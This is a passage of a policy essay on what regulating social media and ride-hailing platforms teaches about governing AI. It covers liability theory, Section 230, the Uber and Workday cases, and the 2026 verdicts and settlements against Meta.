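# Regulatory lessons from social media and ride-sharing platforms for governing AI systems

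## Why compare social media, ride-hailing and AI, and what counts as success

Social media and ride-hailing companies are platforms, meaning that their software connects users with one another, with content or with paid work. On services like Facebook and TikTok, users write the posts and the company's software determines who sees them. On services like Uber and Lyft, passengers use an app to order a car from a driver whom the company usually treats as self-employed. Both industries grew very large before legislators and courts had settled what the companies were responsible for. MySpace had a million monthly users in 2004, Facebook had a billion by 2012, and by 2024 more than half the world's population used social media, according to the think tank ITIF (2025).

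The main legal dispute in each industry was whether a company is responsible for other people's conduct, such as a social media company for what its users post or a ride-hailing company for the people who drive for it. The companies argued in much the same way that they supplied the technology and somebody else did the harm. In the United States, a 1996 law, Section 230, protects online services from most liability for their users' posts. Ride-hailing companies had no such protection, and much of their fight was over worker classification, the legal decision whether someone is an employee, self-employed, or in a category between the two.

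Companies that sell AI products now face a similar question, and governments are turning to methods they first tried on platforms, including fines, licences, compulsory risk reports and lawsuits over product design. How well those methods work for AI depends a good deal on attribution.

### From a harm to a company that answers for it

Attribution means showing that a harm occurred, what caused it, and which person or company is responsible for that cause. A company can be held accountable only if all three are shown.

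In August 2023 an Uber driver in Orange County, California, stopped at a highway off-ramp after one of his two passengers vomited in the car. All three got out, and traffic struck and killed the other passenger, Emily Normandin-Parker, who was 23. The harm was obvious, but the cause was harder to establish because neither the driver nor the friend saw the collision. According to Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026), the arbitrator, a retired judge named Richard Stone, found nobody's testimony entirely credible. He still had enough evidence to find that the driver had stopped illegally, in anger, and abandoned two women he knew were drunk.

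In its defence, Uber called itself a technology platform that connects riders with independent drivers, and it relied on Proposition 22, the 2020 ballot measure that fixed the drivers' status as contractors in California. Stone held the company vicariously liable, which means liable for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. *Uber ordered to pay $40 million after stranded passenger killed on highway* (Sumagaysay, 2026) reports the reasoning that the key voter materials for Proposition 22 discussed benefits and employment status but said "not a word" about the companies' liability. Each parent received $20 million. But an arbitrator's award sets no precedent, and a settlement also leaves the legal question unanswered. Uber settled with one plaintiff just before opening statements in a federal test trial over alleged sexual assaults by drivers, according to Law360's *Uber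 Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial*.

With social media, the difficulty tends to come earlier, in proving what caused the harm. *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) describes incitement to violence in Myanmar as one of the crises that turned the public against technology companies in the 2010s. The violence was plain to see, but ethnic hatred in Myanmar was older than Facebook. To establish the company's part in the violence, one would have to show that particular posts moved people to act and that Facebook's ranking spread those posts further than they would otherwise have gone. Even then, the company's link to the harm would be indirect, because other people wrote the posts.

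With AI, the chain can fail at the start. Workday sells personnel software, including AI tools that help employers sort job applications. Rejected applicants have been suing it for discrimination in federal court in California since 2023. Applicants screened out by software get a rejection like any other, and many never learn that an employer used AI. Experts offer this as one explanation for why so few such lawsuits exist, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), even though surveys find that more than 80% of US employers use such tools.

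The cause is also disputed. The plaintiffs say the software can pick up stand-ins for disability, such as gaps in an employment history; Workday says it looks only at qualifications. In filings of 10 November 2026, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday said there was no evidence that its AI had scored the more than 15,000 applicants who joined the age claim. It added that two companies had built the three features at issue, using different data, and that each customer turns them on and configures them itself. Workday also denies responsibility, saying it only sells the software and "made none of the decisions" the applicants are contesting. This is close to Uber's defence, except that Uber could point to one driver, while Workday has more than 11,500 client organisations. Judge Rita Lin has let most of the case go forward without deciding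 whether any discrimination took place.

The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability*, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about what caused a harm. It may be unclear whether a company or some background factor caused it, as in Myanmar, or which of several parties did. The Workday case involves both. Shavell proposes making a party pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm, which in theory leads everyone to take the right amount of care. But a court would need a defensible estimate of that probability, and in the Workday case the two sides do not even agree that the software scored the people suing.

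### Whether platforms are a fair guide to AI

Ruth Appel's 2025 position paper, *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn from Social Media Regulation*, argues that lawmakers can save time and avoid known mistakes by studying what happened to platforms. Appel compares what social media and generative AI let people do and draws four recommendations. Companies and governments should counter political bias, and the perception of it, through measures such as transparency, oversight boards and access for researchers. They should address specific worries, such as young people's wellbeing and election integrity, and fund trust and safety teams, the staff who handle abuse on a service. They should also promote computational social science and look beyond their own countries. Most of these recommendations concern preventing harm or learning of it early, and they leave open who pays after harm occurs.

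Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier are more combative in *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, an early 2024 essay on Schneier on Security. They trace social media's damage to five traits that they also find in AI. Advertising rewards companies for holding attention, and targeted advertising rewards surveillance. Virality favours outrage and falsehood. Lock-in keeps unhappy users from leaving, because their friends and data would stay behind, and a few firms gain monopolies. A chatbot that knows its user well could be worse on several of these counts, since the user may be unable to tell honest advice from a paid mention. Sanders and Schneier argue that with AI, unlike social media, it is "not too late", and their remedies include antitrust enforcement, a right to move one's data, limits on advertising and AI tools built by government.

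Napoli and Adi, in *On moving fast and breaking things . . . again*, instead blame how social media was governed. They say officials treated innovation as the guiding principle, trusted companies to regulate themselves and never created a dedicated regulator. Vykhrest, who used to work on safety at TikTok, adds that AI leaves less time to learn on the job, because ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

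However, AI differs from the earlier platforms in several ways. Platforms have long argued that someone else wrote the harmful words, but a chatbot company cannot say that so easily when its own model wrote them. Vykhrest favours the comparison but grants that advanced AI systems "generate, decide and act", whereas social media amplified what users made. This difference should make it easier to argue that a company is responsible for harm, but not to prove that its system caused it. AI also has far more varied uses. Sanders and Schneier themselves expect it in product design, lawmaking and medical diagnosis, where a rule written for news feeds would be of little help. Other firms also build AI models into their own products, so the developer that builds the model and the deployer that puts it to use can each blame the other.

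Part of the difficulty predates AI. Michael Frank's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* (CSIS, 2023) notes that US law had never properly defined liability for faulty software, and that licence agreements and private settlements had filled the gap. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a person its software had failed to recognise as a pedestrian, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber.

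The comparison by business model therefore applies only to some AI products. Workday's hiring tools carry no advertising and nothing on them goes viral, so most of what Sanders and Schneier say about social media doesn't apply to them. The comparison by enforcement applies more widely, because regulators of any product have to find the harm, prove what caused it and impose an effective penalty.

### Rules beforehand and liability afterwards

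Governments can set rules that bind a company before it sells anything, or they can make it liable for harm afterwards. A city, for example, may require a licence before a car takes passengers. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI both require providers to put machine-readable markers on what their systems produce. Under liability, a company may sell first but must pay if a court later holds it responsible for harm, which gives it a reason to be careful.

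How strong a reason? Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, worked this out for a firm that spends *x* on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society does best if the firm minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under liability the firm instead minimises

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

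where *q* is the probability that anyone sues once the harm is done, and *y* is the firm's assets, since it cannot pay out more than it has. A firm that could do $100 million of harm, and could afford to pay for it, but expects a lawsuit in only one case out of ten will take the care appropriate to a harm of $10 million.

A safety standard does not have this weakness, because the firm must meet it whether or not anyone would ever sue. But the regulator in Shavell's model cannot see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safe firms and too lax for the dangerous ones. It is generally best to use both liability and a standard. The standard can then be somewhat lower, because the fear of lawsuits leads the riskier firms to do more than it requires. If *q* is low enough, however, liability adds nothing to the standard. Shavell argued that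 *q* might be low because a harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread thinly over many people, and both are true of the harm to the Workday applicants.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay, whether anyone would sue it, and what each method costs to run. Two of these conflict for AI. Developers usually know their models better than any regulator does, which favours liability, but victims often cannot tell whom to sue, which favours setting rules in advance.

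### What a penalty has to be

The same reasoning gives a formula for deterrence:

expected penalty = chance of being caught and proved liable × size of the penalty

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) treats a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction as an expected punishment of $100. According to Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, an offender goes ahead if the gain is larger than the expected penalty. Suppose a company would gain $100 million from a harmful practice and has a 10% chance of being penalized. A $500 million penalty has an expected cost of only $50 million, so the practice is still profitable. The penalty has to exceed $1 billion before the company does better by stopping.

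That 10% is the product of the three links. Suppose someone notices the harm half the time, investigators can show the cause in half of those cases, and a court holds the company responsible in 40% of the cases where the cause is shown. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10. If the company moves the practice into an AI product where investigators can show the cause only one time in ten, the overall chance drops to 2%, and the penalty has to exceed $5 billion.

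Legislators cannot keep raising penalties to make up for poor attribution. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so deterrence falls short when the penalty exceeds its assets, as Polinsky and Shavell show. Stigler adds that an offender has no reason to stop at a small offence if a large one carries the same severe penalty. Courts cannot simply relax the standard of proof either, because a company that may be punished even when innocent has less reason to behave well. The remaining option is to raise the chance of proof. Polinsky and Shavell observe that private lawsuits work when victims know who injured them, and that public enforcement may be the better choice when they do not. A rejected applicant cannot find out whether software scored the application, but an agency with the power to demand records might.

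Real penalties are hard to judge by the formula. Uber owes Normandin-Parker's parents $40 million. Sumagaysay reports that the company's net income was more than $2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate $40 million is less than two days' profit. But judging the penalty requires knowing how much Uber saves by not supervising its drivers more closely, and outsiders do not know that amount.

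### Three tests of enforcement

A large penalty also does not prove that enforcement worked. Stigler's example was the US Federal Trade Commission, which accounted for its policing of fur and textile labels in fiscal 1966 by reporting 12,625 plant inspections and 213 settled cases. The agency could count its inspections and settlements but had no criterion for judging whether they had succeeded.

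A regulation's success can be judged by whether the company changed its conduct, whether the harm fell, and whether the result lasted. A change of conduct is the easiest to observe, but a company can satisfy an order on paper while the harm continues. Showing that the harm fell requires a measurement from before the change and some way to rule out other explanations. If nobody can trace a harm to a product, nobody can show that a law reduced it either. It may take years to learn whether a result lasts. Companies find substitutes for forbidden practices, voters and courts undo rules, and higher levels of government sometimes override lower ones.

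Stone's award shows that a company can be penalized without any clear change in its conduct. He wrote that Uber should change its approach to passenger safety, and that it would otherwise carry on "at its own substantial risk". Uber replied that Stone was wrong to hold it responsible and that it was already investing in safety, including guidance to drivers on avoiding unsafe drop-off spots. So far neither side has pointed to anything Uber does differently because of the award.

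## United States: from immunity for users' posts to trials over app design

For about 25 years, Section 230 ended most lawsuits over users' posts before a jury heard any evidence. Lawyers then got around it by suing over how an app works instead of what people post there. In 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lost three jury trials and agreed to pay $17 billion to stop a fourth. The amounts in the jury cases range from $6 million to $25 billion, mostly because the plaintiffs had to prove very different things.

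### Why Congress protected online services

In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, wrote on its finance bulletin board that the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for libel. Libel law has long treated a newspaper as responsible for whatever it prints, but a bookseller as responsible only for books that it knows, or should know, are libellous. In 1991 a federal court had treated the online service CompuServe like a bookseller because it did not review what appeared on its forums. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service and used guidelines, screening software and board leaders to keep offensive posts off its boards. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) a New York court held that this made Prodigy a publisher, like a newspaper, which meant that moderating posts could increase a service's legal risk.

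Members of Congress Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to reverse that result. Under its key sentence, no provider of an "interactive computer service" shall "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided (quoted in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). Another clause protects services that remove material in good faith. A person injured by a post can still sue whoever wrote it.

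In Section 230, Congress left unclear whether a company is liable for a harmful post that it knows about and leaves up. Soon after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, somebody posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts joking about the attack and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the advertisements, but furious strangers called him, at the worst point about every two minutes. AOL took down the first advertisement after he complained, but more appeared. Zeran argued that AOL was liable at least as a bookseller would be, once he had told it about the posts. In *Zeran v. AOL* (1997) a federal appeals court disagreed, holding that a bookseller's liability is a kind of publisher's liability, which Section 230 rules out. The judges reasoned that otherwise a service would have to investigate every complaint or delete whatever anyone complained about.

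After other courts followed *Zeran*, a platform could usually ignore a complaint without legal risk. In Shavell's model of liability, a company takes less care as the chance of a lawsuit falls, and for harms from users' posts that chance was now close to zero.

### Suing over the product

The New Mexico court and many others apply a test under which a company is immune if it runs an online service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of information, and someone else provided that information. Plaintiffs who allege a design defect argue that the product's own features caused the harm, not what others posted on it. They are trying to sue the company as a manufacturer, so that the second condition is not met.

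The approach succeeded in *Lemmon v. Snap*, which a federal appeals court in California decided in 2021. The messaging app Snapchat had a "Speed Filter" that printed a user's speed on a photo or video. The app also gave out trophies and other rewards without explaining how to earn them, and many users believed that going over 100 miles an hour would earn them one. Three young men in Wisconsin died in 2017 when their car left the road at about 113 miles an hour. One of them had opened Snapchat shortly before to record their speed. Their parents sued Snap for negligent design, and the judges let the case proceed. A manufacturer has a duty to make a reasonably safe product, and Snap could have met it by removing the filter, without reading or deleting any messages.

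Recommendations are harder to separate from posts. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, a student whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris in 2015, sued Google, arguing that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. In 2023 the Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez v. Google* without settling whether Section 230 covers recommendations. The family's claim looked likely to fail anyway, because the Court ruled the same day, in a similar case against Twitter, that merely hosting and recommending such material did not amount to aiding a terrorist attack.

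A year later the Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited how platforms could moderate content. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) it sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority explained that when a company chooses and arranges other people's posts in a feed, that is expression protected by the First Amendment. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave.

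Within weeks, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia used this reasoning against TikTok. The company's algorithm had shown ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a "Blackout Challenge" video, which encouraged viewers to choke themselves, and she accidentally hanged herself. The judges held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that if a feed is the company's own expression, it is not information that somebody else provided, so Section 230 does not protect it.

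*Anderson* gave plaintiffs a way around Section 230, but it may expose their claims to a First Amendment defense. The more a feed looks like the company's own speech, the stronger the company's claim to constitutional protection. Plaintiffs therefore did best to focus on features that are neither a user's post nor much of a statement by the company, such as notifications, endless scrolling and counts of "likes". In 2025, Nevada's Supreme Court allowed a claim of this kind against TikTok to proceed, holding that it rested on an alleged duty to provide a reasonably safe app, not on any failure to remove posts. None of these rulings established that a company had harmed anyone. They only let the lawsuits continue, but that was a large change because it allowed plaintiffs to demand the companies' internal documents.

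### The Los Angeles verdict

K.G.M., as court papers call her, brought the first social media addiction claim to reach a jury. She is from Chico, California, and was 20 at the time of the trial. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), she started using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later. She testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had received. She developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's looks. Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, as the defendants.

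The jury saw an internal Meta document that read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another memo, 11-year-olds were four times more likely to return to Instagram than to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. In response, the companies cited K.G.M.'s medical records, which described emotional and physical abuse at home, and pointed out that her therapist had never noted social media as a factor.

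Jurors had to decide whether the companies should have known that their platforms endangered children, whether they had designed them negligently, and whether the platforms were a "substantial factor" in the plaintiff's mental health problems, as Fox Business reported in *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). A substantial factor must contribute more than trivially to the harm, but it need not be the only cause. The abuse at home was therefore not a complete defence, since jurors could accept that it had damaged her and still find that the apps had made things worse.

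After about 43 hours of deliberation, the jury found both companies negligent on 25 March 2026. It also found that they had failed to warn users of the risks, according to Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million to punish the companies. Meta's share of the total is $4.2 million, equal to about eleven minutes of its 2025 revenue.

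The verdict matters more for its effect on the roughly 2,000 other lawsuits that were pending than for the award itself. K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps both sides estimate the value of the remaining cases. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the award was not a huge sum for the companies but that thousands of claims would follow. The law professor Eric Goldman considers this potential liability a danger to the whole industry (*Comments on the Jury Verdict in the Los Angeles Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026).

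However, one win is a poor basis for estimating what thousands of other cases are worth. A second test case was dismissed. Goldman told the Daily Journal that each side tries to choose test cases that suit it, and that settlements partly defeat the purpose of test cases. Judge Carolyn Kuhl scheduled three more plaintiffs for trial starting 28 October 2026.

On 9 June Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found ample evidence for the jury's conclusions, including the punitive award, and rejected the companies' defences under the First Amendment and Section 230, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal in early July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too, ABC News reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

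### New Mexico's child-safety case

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued in 2023. According to *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing on the New Mexico Legislature's website, he argued that Meta's design choices and misleading statements, not its users' posts, had exposed children to sexual exploitation and other harms.

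*New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law*, from CBS News, describes how state investigators had set up accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual solicitations they received and what Meta did about them. This was a simple way to solve part of the attribution problem. The state did not have to find victims willing to testify or rely on anyone's memory of what an app had shown them years ago, because its own investigators had seen the solicitations arrive. The decoy accounts could not show how often real children had the same experience, but the jury was mainly comparing what Meta had told the public with what it knew. Jurors considered statements by the company's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, and the head of safety, Antigone Davis.

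To set the penalty for deception, the jury still had to count the violations. The judge told jurors to estimate how many under-18s in New Mexico used the platforms because they had not been properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been. The jurors settled on 75,000 violations and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each. The state had asked for more than $2 billion, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). Meta's lawyer objected that the state had offered no expert to support its figure, Bloomberg Government reported in *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026).

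In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard a second phase of the case, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. Public nuisance is an old doctrine that lets a government make someone clean up a thing that harms the community at large. New Mexico's courts have applied it to polluted groundwater and a rowdy dance hall. Meta compared itself to a polluting factory, and argued that a court may order the factory to stop polluting but may not close it or dictate what it makes. Biedscheid adopted the comparison and used it to rule against Meta. In his ruling, the platforms were the factory, posts and advertisements were its product, and the pollution was psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation.

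Some of the evidence came from Meta's own tests. In June 2019 its staff found that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to adults who seek out children for abuse were teenagers. In October 2020 an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of contacts between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director and whistleblower, testified that a product built to connect people with their interests will connect them with little girls just as effectively if that is their interest.

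Biedscheid accepted that teenagers had many other troubles and that Meta was not the only company involved. In one survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, against 50% for Instagram. Sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images, happens mostly on Snapchat. None of this excused Meta, because under New Mexico law a cause must be a significant link to the harm but needn't be the only one. It did reduce the amount Meta had to pay. The state wanted Meta to fund a 15-year programme. On 6 August Biedscheid cut the programme to five years, adjusted for Meta's market share and ordered the company to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment. The total for the two phases is $942 million.

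He also ordered changes for users under 18 in New Mexico. Meta must hide like counts by default, stop most push notifications at night and during school hours, and cap use at 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram. It may not recommend a minor's account to an adult the minor isn't connected to, and it must keep minors out of romantic or sexualised exchanges with its AI chatbots.

But Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or the recommendation algorithms, although he had found that they help make the apps "irresistibly compelling" for many teenagers. Those features determine how users see other people's posts, so an order against them might violate the First Amendment and Section 230. They are also standard across the industry, and the case before him involved only one company. He imposed weaker age checks than he thought children needed, because strict ones would push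 them to other apps and a federal privacy law limits what data a company may collect from children under 13. He refused the state's request for an outside monitor as too vague. Instead, Meta will report on its own compliance twice a year.

Meta said it would appeal, according to WNYC's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*. The five-year period stops running during an appeal if the company posts a bond.

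### The $17 billion settlement

Twenty-nine states sued Meta together in federal court in 2023, alleging that it had hidden what it knew about addictive features and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The trial opened in Oakland in August 2026 with four states going first. In its second week, on 26 August, Meta settled with 47 states for $17 billion over ten years, as Ortutay and Chan reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held a hearing and approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

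*California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (Ruwitch, 2026) lists the main terms. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta will not show like counts on minors' posts or offer them filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and it must offer a feed that is not personalised by an algorithm. It may not make misleading statements about its safety features. An independent auditor will assess whether the measures are in place and how well they work, and will have broad access to information and the right to talk to the attorneys general.

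These terms go further than Biedscheid thought he could. His cap averages three hours a day, and he had refused both an outside monitor and any change to the algorithms. A company can agree to terms that a court might have no power to impose, and Meta had reason to agree, since it had estimated in a court filing that the penalties in the Oakland case could have reached $1.4 trillion. Experts thought that figure unlikely, if not impossible, but it shows how large the total can grow when a law sets a fixed penalty per violation and a product has millions of users.

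Meta may pay less than the headline figure. It puts the total at $18 billion, apparently including a large award to Texas, but will release 30% of that, about $5.3 billion, only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections, including a one-hour daily limit, and between them pay the states the same amount. The condition protects Meta from losing teenagers to less restricted rivals, which also worried Biedscheid. It also gives the states a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to pursue those rivals. Even if Meta pays in full, $1.7 billion a year is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

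The auditor may be the most useful part. Béjar testified that Meta's internal studies found far more young people having harmful experiences than the company admitted in public. The states also questioned Mosseri about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close Instagram. He had promoted it publicly, but few teenagers used it. Such a feature satisfies a requirement to offer safety tools without changing much, and an outsider with access to the usage figures can see that. No such audit has yet shown whether the new limits reduce harm.

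### The $25 billion privacy judgment

Meta's largest loss came in a separate lawsuit, unrelated to teenagers, that New Mexico filed in 2021 after the revelation that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested personal data from millions of Facebook users. On 25 September 2026 a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders were misleading. Their subjects included who could see users' data and how the company dealt with hate speech and misinformation. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* notes that the jury considered all 26 wilful.

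The jury multiplied the number of those statements by their potential audience in New Mexico to get more than 43 million violations, according to Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*. At $5,000 each, the penalty would be about $219 billion. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew ruled that state law would justify such a sum but reduced it to $25 billion. Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion. Interest runs at 15% a year until Meta pays, and Mathew has not yet decided whether to order changes in its conduct, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026).

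The weak point of the judgment is its count of violations, which works out at about 1.7 million people per statement in a state that had 1.4 million active Facebook users and 2.1 million inhabitants in 2020. If the jury had counted every inhabitant once, the maximum penalty would have been $10.5 billion. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Knauth and Novak Jones that the most vulnerable part of the judgment was counting violations without proof that any particular person had seen a statement or relied on it. Meta says it will win on appeal, and it could argue that the penalty breaches the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

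### Proving an injury and proving a deception

To win her individual case, K.G.M. had to show that she was ill, that the apps had contributed substantially to her illness, and that the companies had been negligent. The defence could question her about her childhood and her therapist's notes. After a five-week trial, she won an amount that was negligible for companies of that size.

To prove its deception claims, New Mexico had to show that Meta had wilfully made misleading statements or left out what it should have disclosed. The state did not have to settle the difficult question of what social media does to a teenager's mind, because telling parents that a product is safe while knowing otherwise is unlawful whether or not their child comes to harm. Harm mattered only in counting the violations. Jurors in the child-safety case had to estimate how many young people would have acted differently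 if they had known the truth, which is a modest form of causation, while the jury in the privacy case counted a potential audience. That difference helps explain why the child-safety verdict was for $375 million and the privacy verdict led to a judgment of $25 billion.

The company's own documents were valuable in both kinds of case, and they are strongest as evidence of what the company knew. According to a presentation from August 2022, 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. Nobody who had seen that figure could honestly have denied knowing of a problem. The figure is weak evidence of what caused the behaviour, because the same teenagers might have been compulsive about something else.

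The documents are also good evidence that design affects how much people use an app. In a graphic from May 2020, Meta's researchers drew an arrow from fewer notifications to fewer sessions, and another from fewer sessions to less time spent. A platform can change a feature for only some users and compare the results, which outsiders can rarely do.

Much of this became public only through insiders or court orders. The states' investigation followed 2021 articles in The Wall Street Journal, which drew on documents copied by a former employee, Frances Haugen. Béjar later testified in New Mexico and Oakland. Relying on such material is risky because a company whose research has been used as evidence in court may decide to do less of it. Biedscheid's order partly addresses this by requiring Meta to keep its data library open to outside researchers and letting university review boards, not Meta,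 decide who qualifies.

### What is known about harm to teenagers

Notifications increase social media use, but experts remain divided on whether that use makes teenagers ill. In New Mexico, the share of high-school students who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness was 16% higher in 2023 than in 2013, and major depressive episodes among young people more than doubled over about the same period. Students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely than other students to have symptoms of depression, and 25% more likely to have attempted suicide.

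This comparison cannot show whether the apps caused the depression. Depression may lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones, and abuse or poverty may cause both. One of the state's experts, Zachary Ward, adjusted for the other factors recorded in the 2023 student survey. He estimated that 21% of the 11-to-17-year-olds who had at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. His estimate depends on the survey having covered every relevant factor. Even if it is correct, about four in five would have had the concern anyway, so the figure supports a state's claim about a population much better than it would support any one teenager's claim.

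Experiments are more informative because the researchers decide who cuts down on social media. The psychologist Jean Twenge testified that people who reduce or give up social media in these experiments become less lonely and depressed, and that most studies following teenagers over time also point to harm. Three experts for Meta replied that the research does not definitively establish causation. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had earlier reviewed the literature and found that it did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

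Biedscheid sided with the state, finding that Meta's experts had considered too narrow a range of evidence. Part of the disagreement is about standards of proof. A civil court decides whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, given all the evidence it has heard, whereas a scientific committee may require studies that rule out other explanations. The evidence makes it likely that heavy use harms some teenagers, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that social media explains most of the rise in depression.

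Researchers separately dispute whether "addiction" is the right word. The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), says there are no clear diagnostic criteria for social media addiction. Some researchers think it has enough in common with other addictions to justify the word, including loss of control and continued use despite harm. Others object that the studies rely on self-reports and that nobody has replicated the findings. Nesi would reserve the word for the small number of people who cannot stop even though their use seriously impairs their lives. She thinks this narrower use strengthens the case against the companies, because calling every teenager an addict shifts attention from the apps' design to the diagnosis.

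The verdicts depended little on whether the plaintiffs' use was called addiction. The Los Angeles jury had to find negligence that was a substantial factor in causing harm, but it did not have to find a medical condition, and Biedscheid considered the choice between "addiction" and "problematic use" irrelevant. The difference may still matter for the thousands of plaintiffs whose cases are pending. If only a small minority of users are unable to stop, many plaintiffs will struggle to show that they belong to it.

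### Whether design can be separated from content

Critics of the verdicts also make a more basic objection, that the design claims are really claims about content. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand What* (2026), Mike Masnick imagines an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, but where every video shows paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it, so the harm depends on users' posts, and Section 230 exists to protect companies from liability for those. Goldman adds that a social media service consists of other people's content and that arranging it is what publishers do, so the line between design and publication seems "illusory". Calvert (2026), in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*, questions the jury's finding that other people's content was not what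 harmed K.G.M. If the critics are right, small forums are at risk as well as Meta, because every site that sorts posts has made a design choice.

Masnick's paint-drying example shows only that interesting content is necessary for the harm. A harm can have several necessary conditions, and the law may hold a company responsible for the one it controls. Nobody would have died in *Lemmon* without a fast car, but Snap still had to face a lawsuit over its filter. Similarly, a company chooses when to send notifications, and it could stop sending them at two in the morning without changing users' posts.

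Goldman's argument is much stronger when applied to recommendation algorithms, since choosing which post comes next is hard to distinguish from editing. Biedscheid's judgment supports this. He held that Section 230 did not bar the state's claim, because the claim concerned design, but he refused to order changes to the algorithms, autoplay or infinite scroll, partly because of Section 230. In effect, he distinguished features that can be changed without altering the posts, such as like counts and notifications, from features that determine which posts people see and how. An appeals court could accept that distinction and still overturn a verdict if the jury had relied on features of the second kind.

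Meta argues that the plaintiffs' theory tries to "improperly circumvent" Section 230, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Kuhl has repeatedly rejected that argument, but her rulings do not bind higher courts. Goldman told Bloomberg Government for *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates* that the trials could "get entirely vaporized". If a higher court accepted Meta's argument, New Mexico's deception claims would be more likely to survive than K.G.M.'s claims, because New Mexico's rest largely on Meta's own statements to the public. Such a ruling would not in itself undo the settlement with the states, because Meta agreed to it.

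## Europe: from deadlines for removing posts to audits of risk

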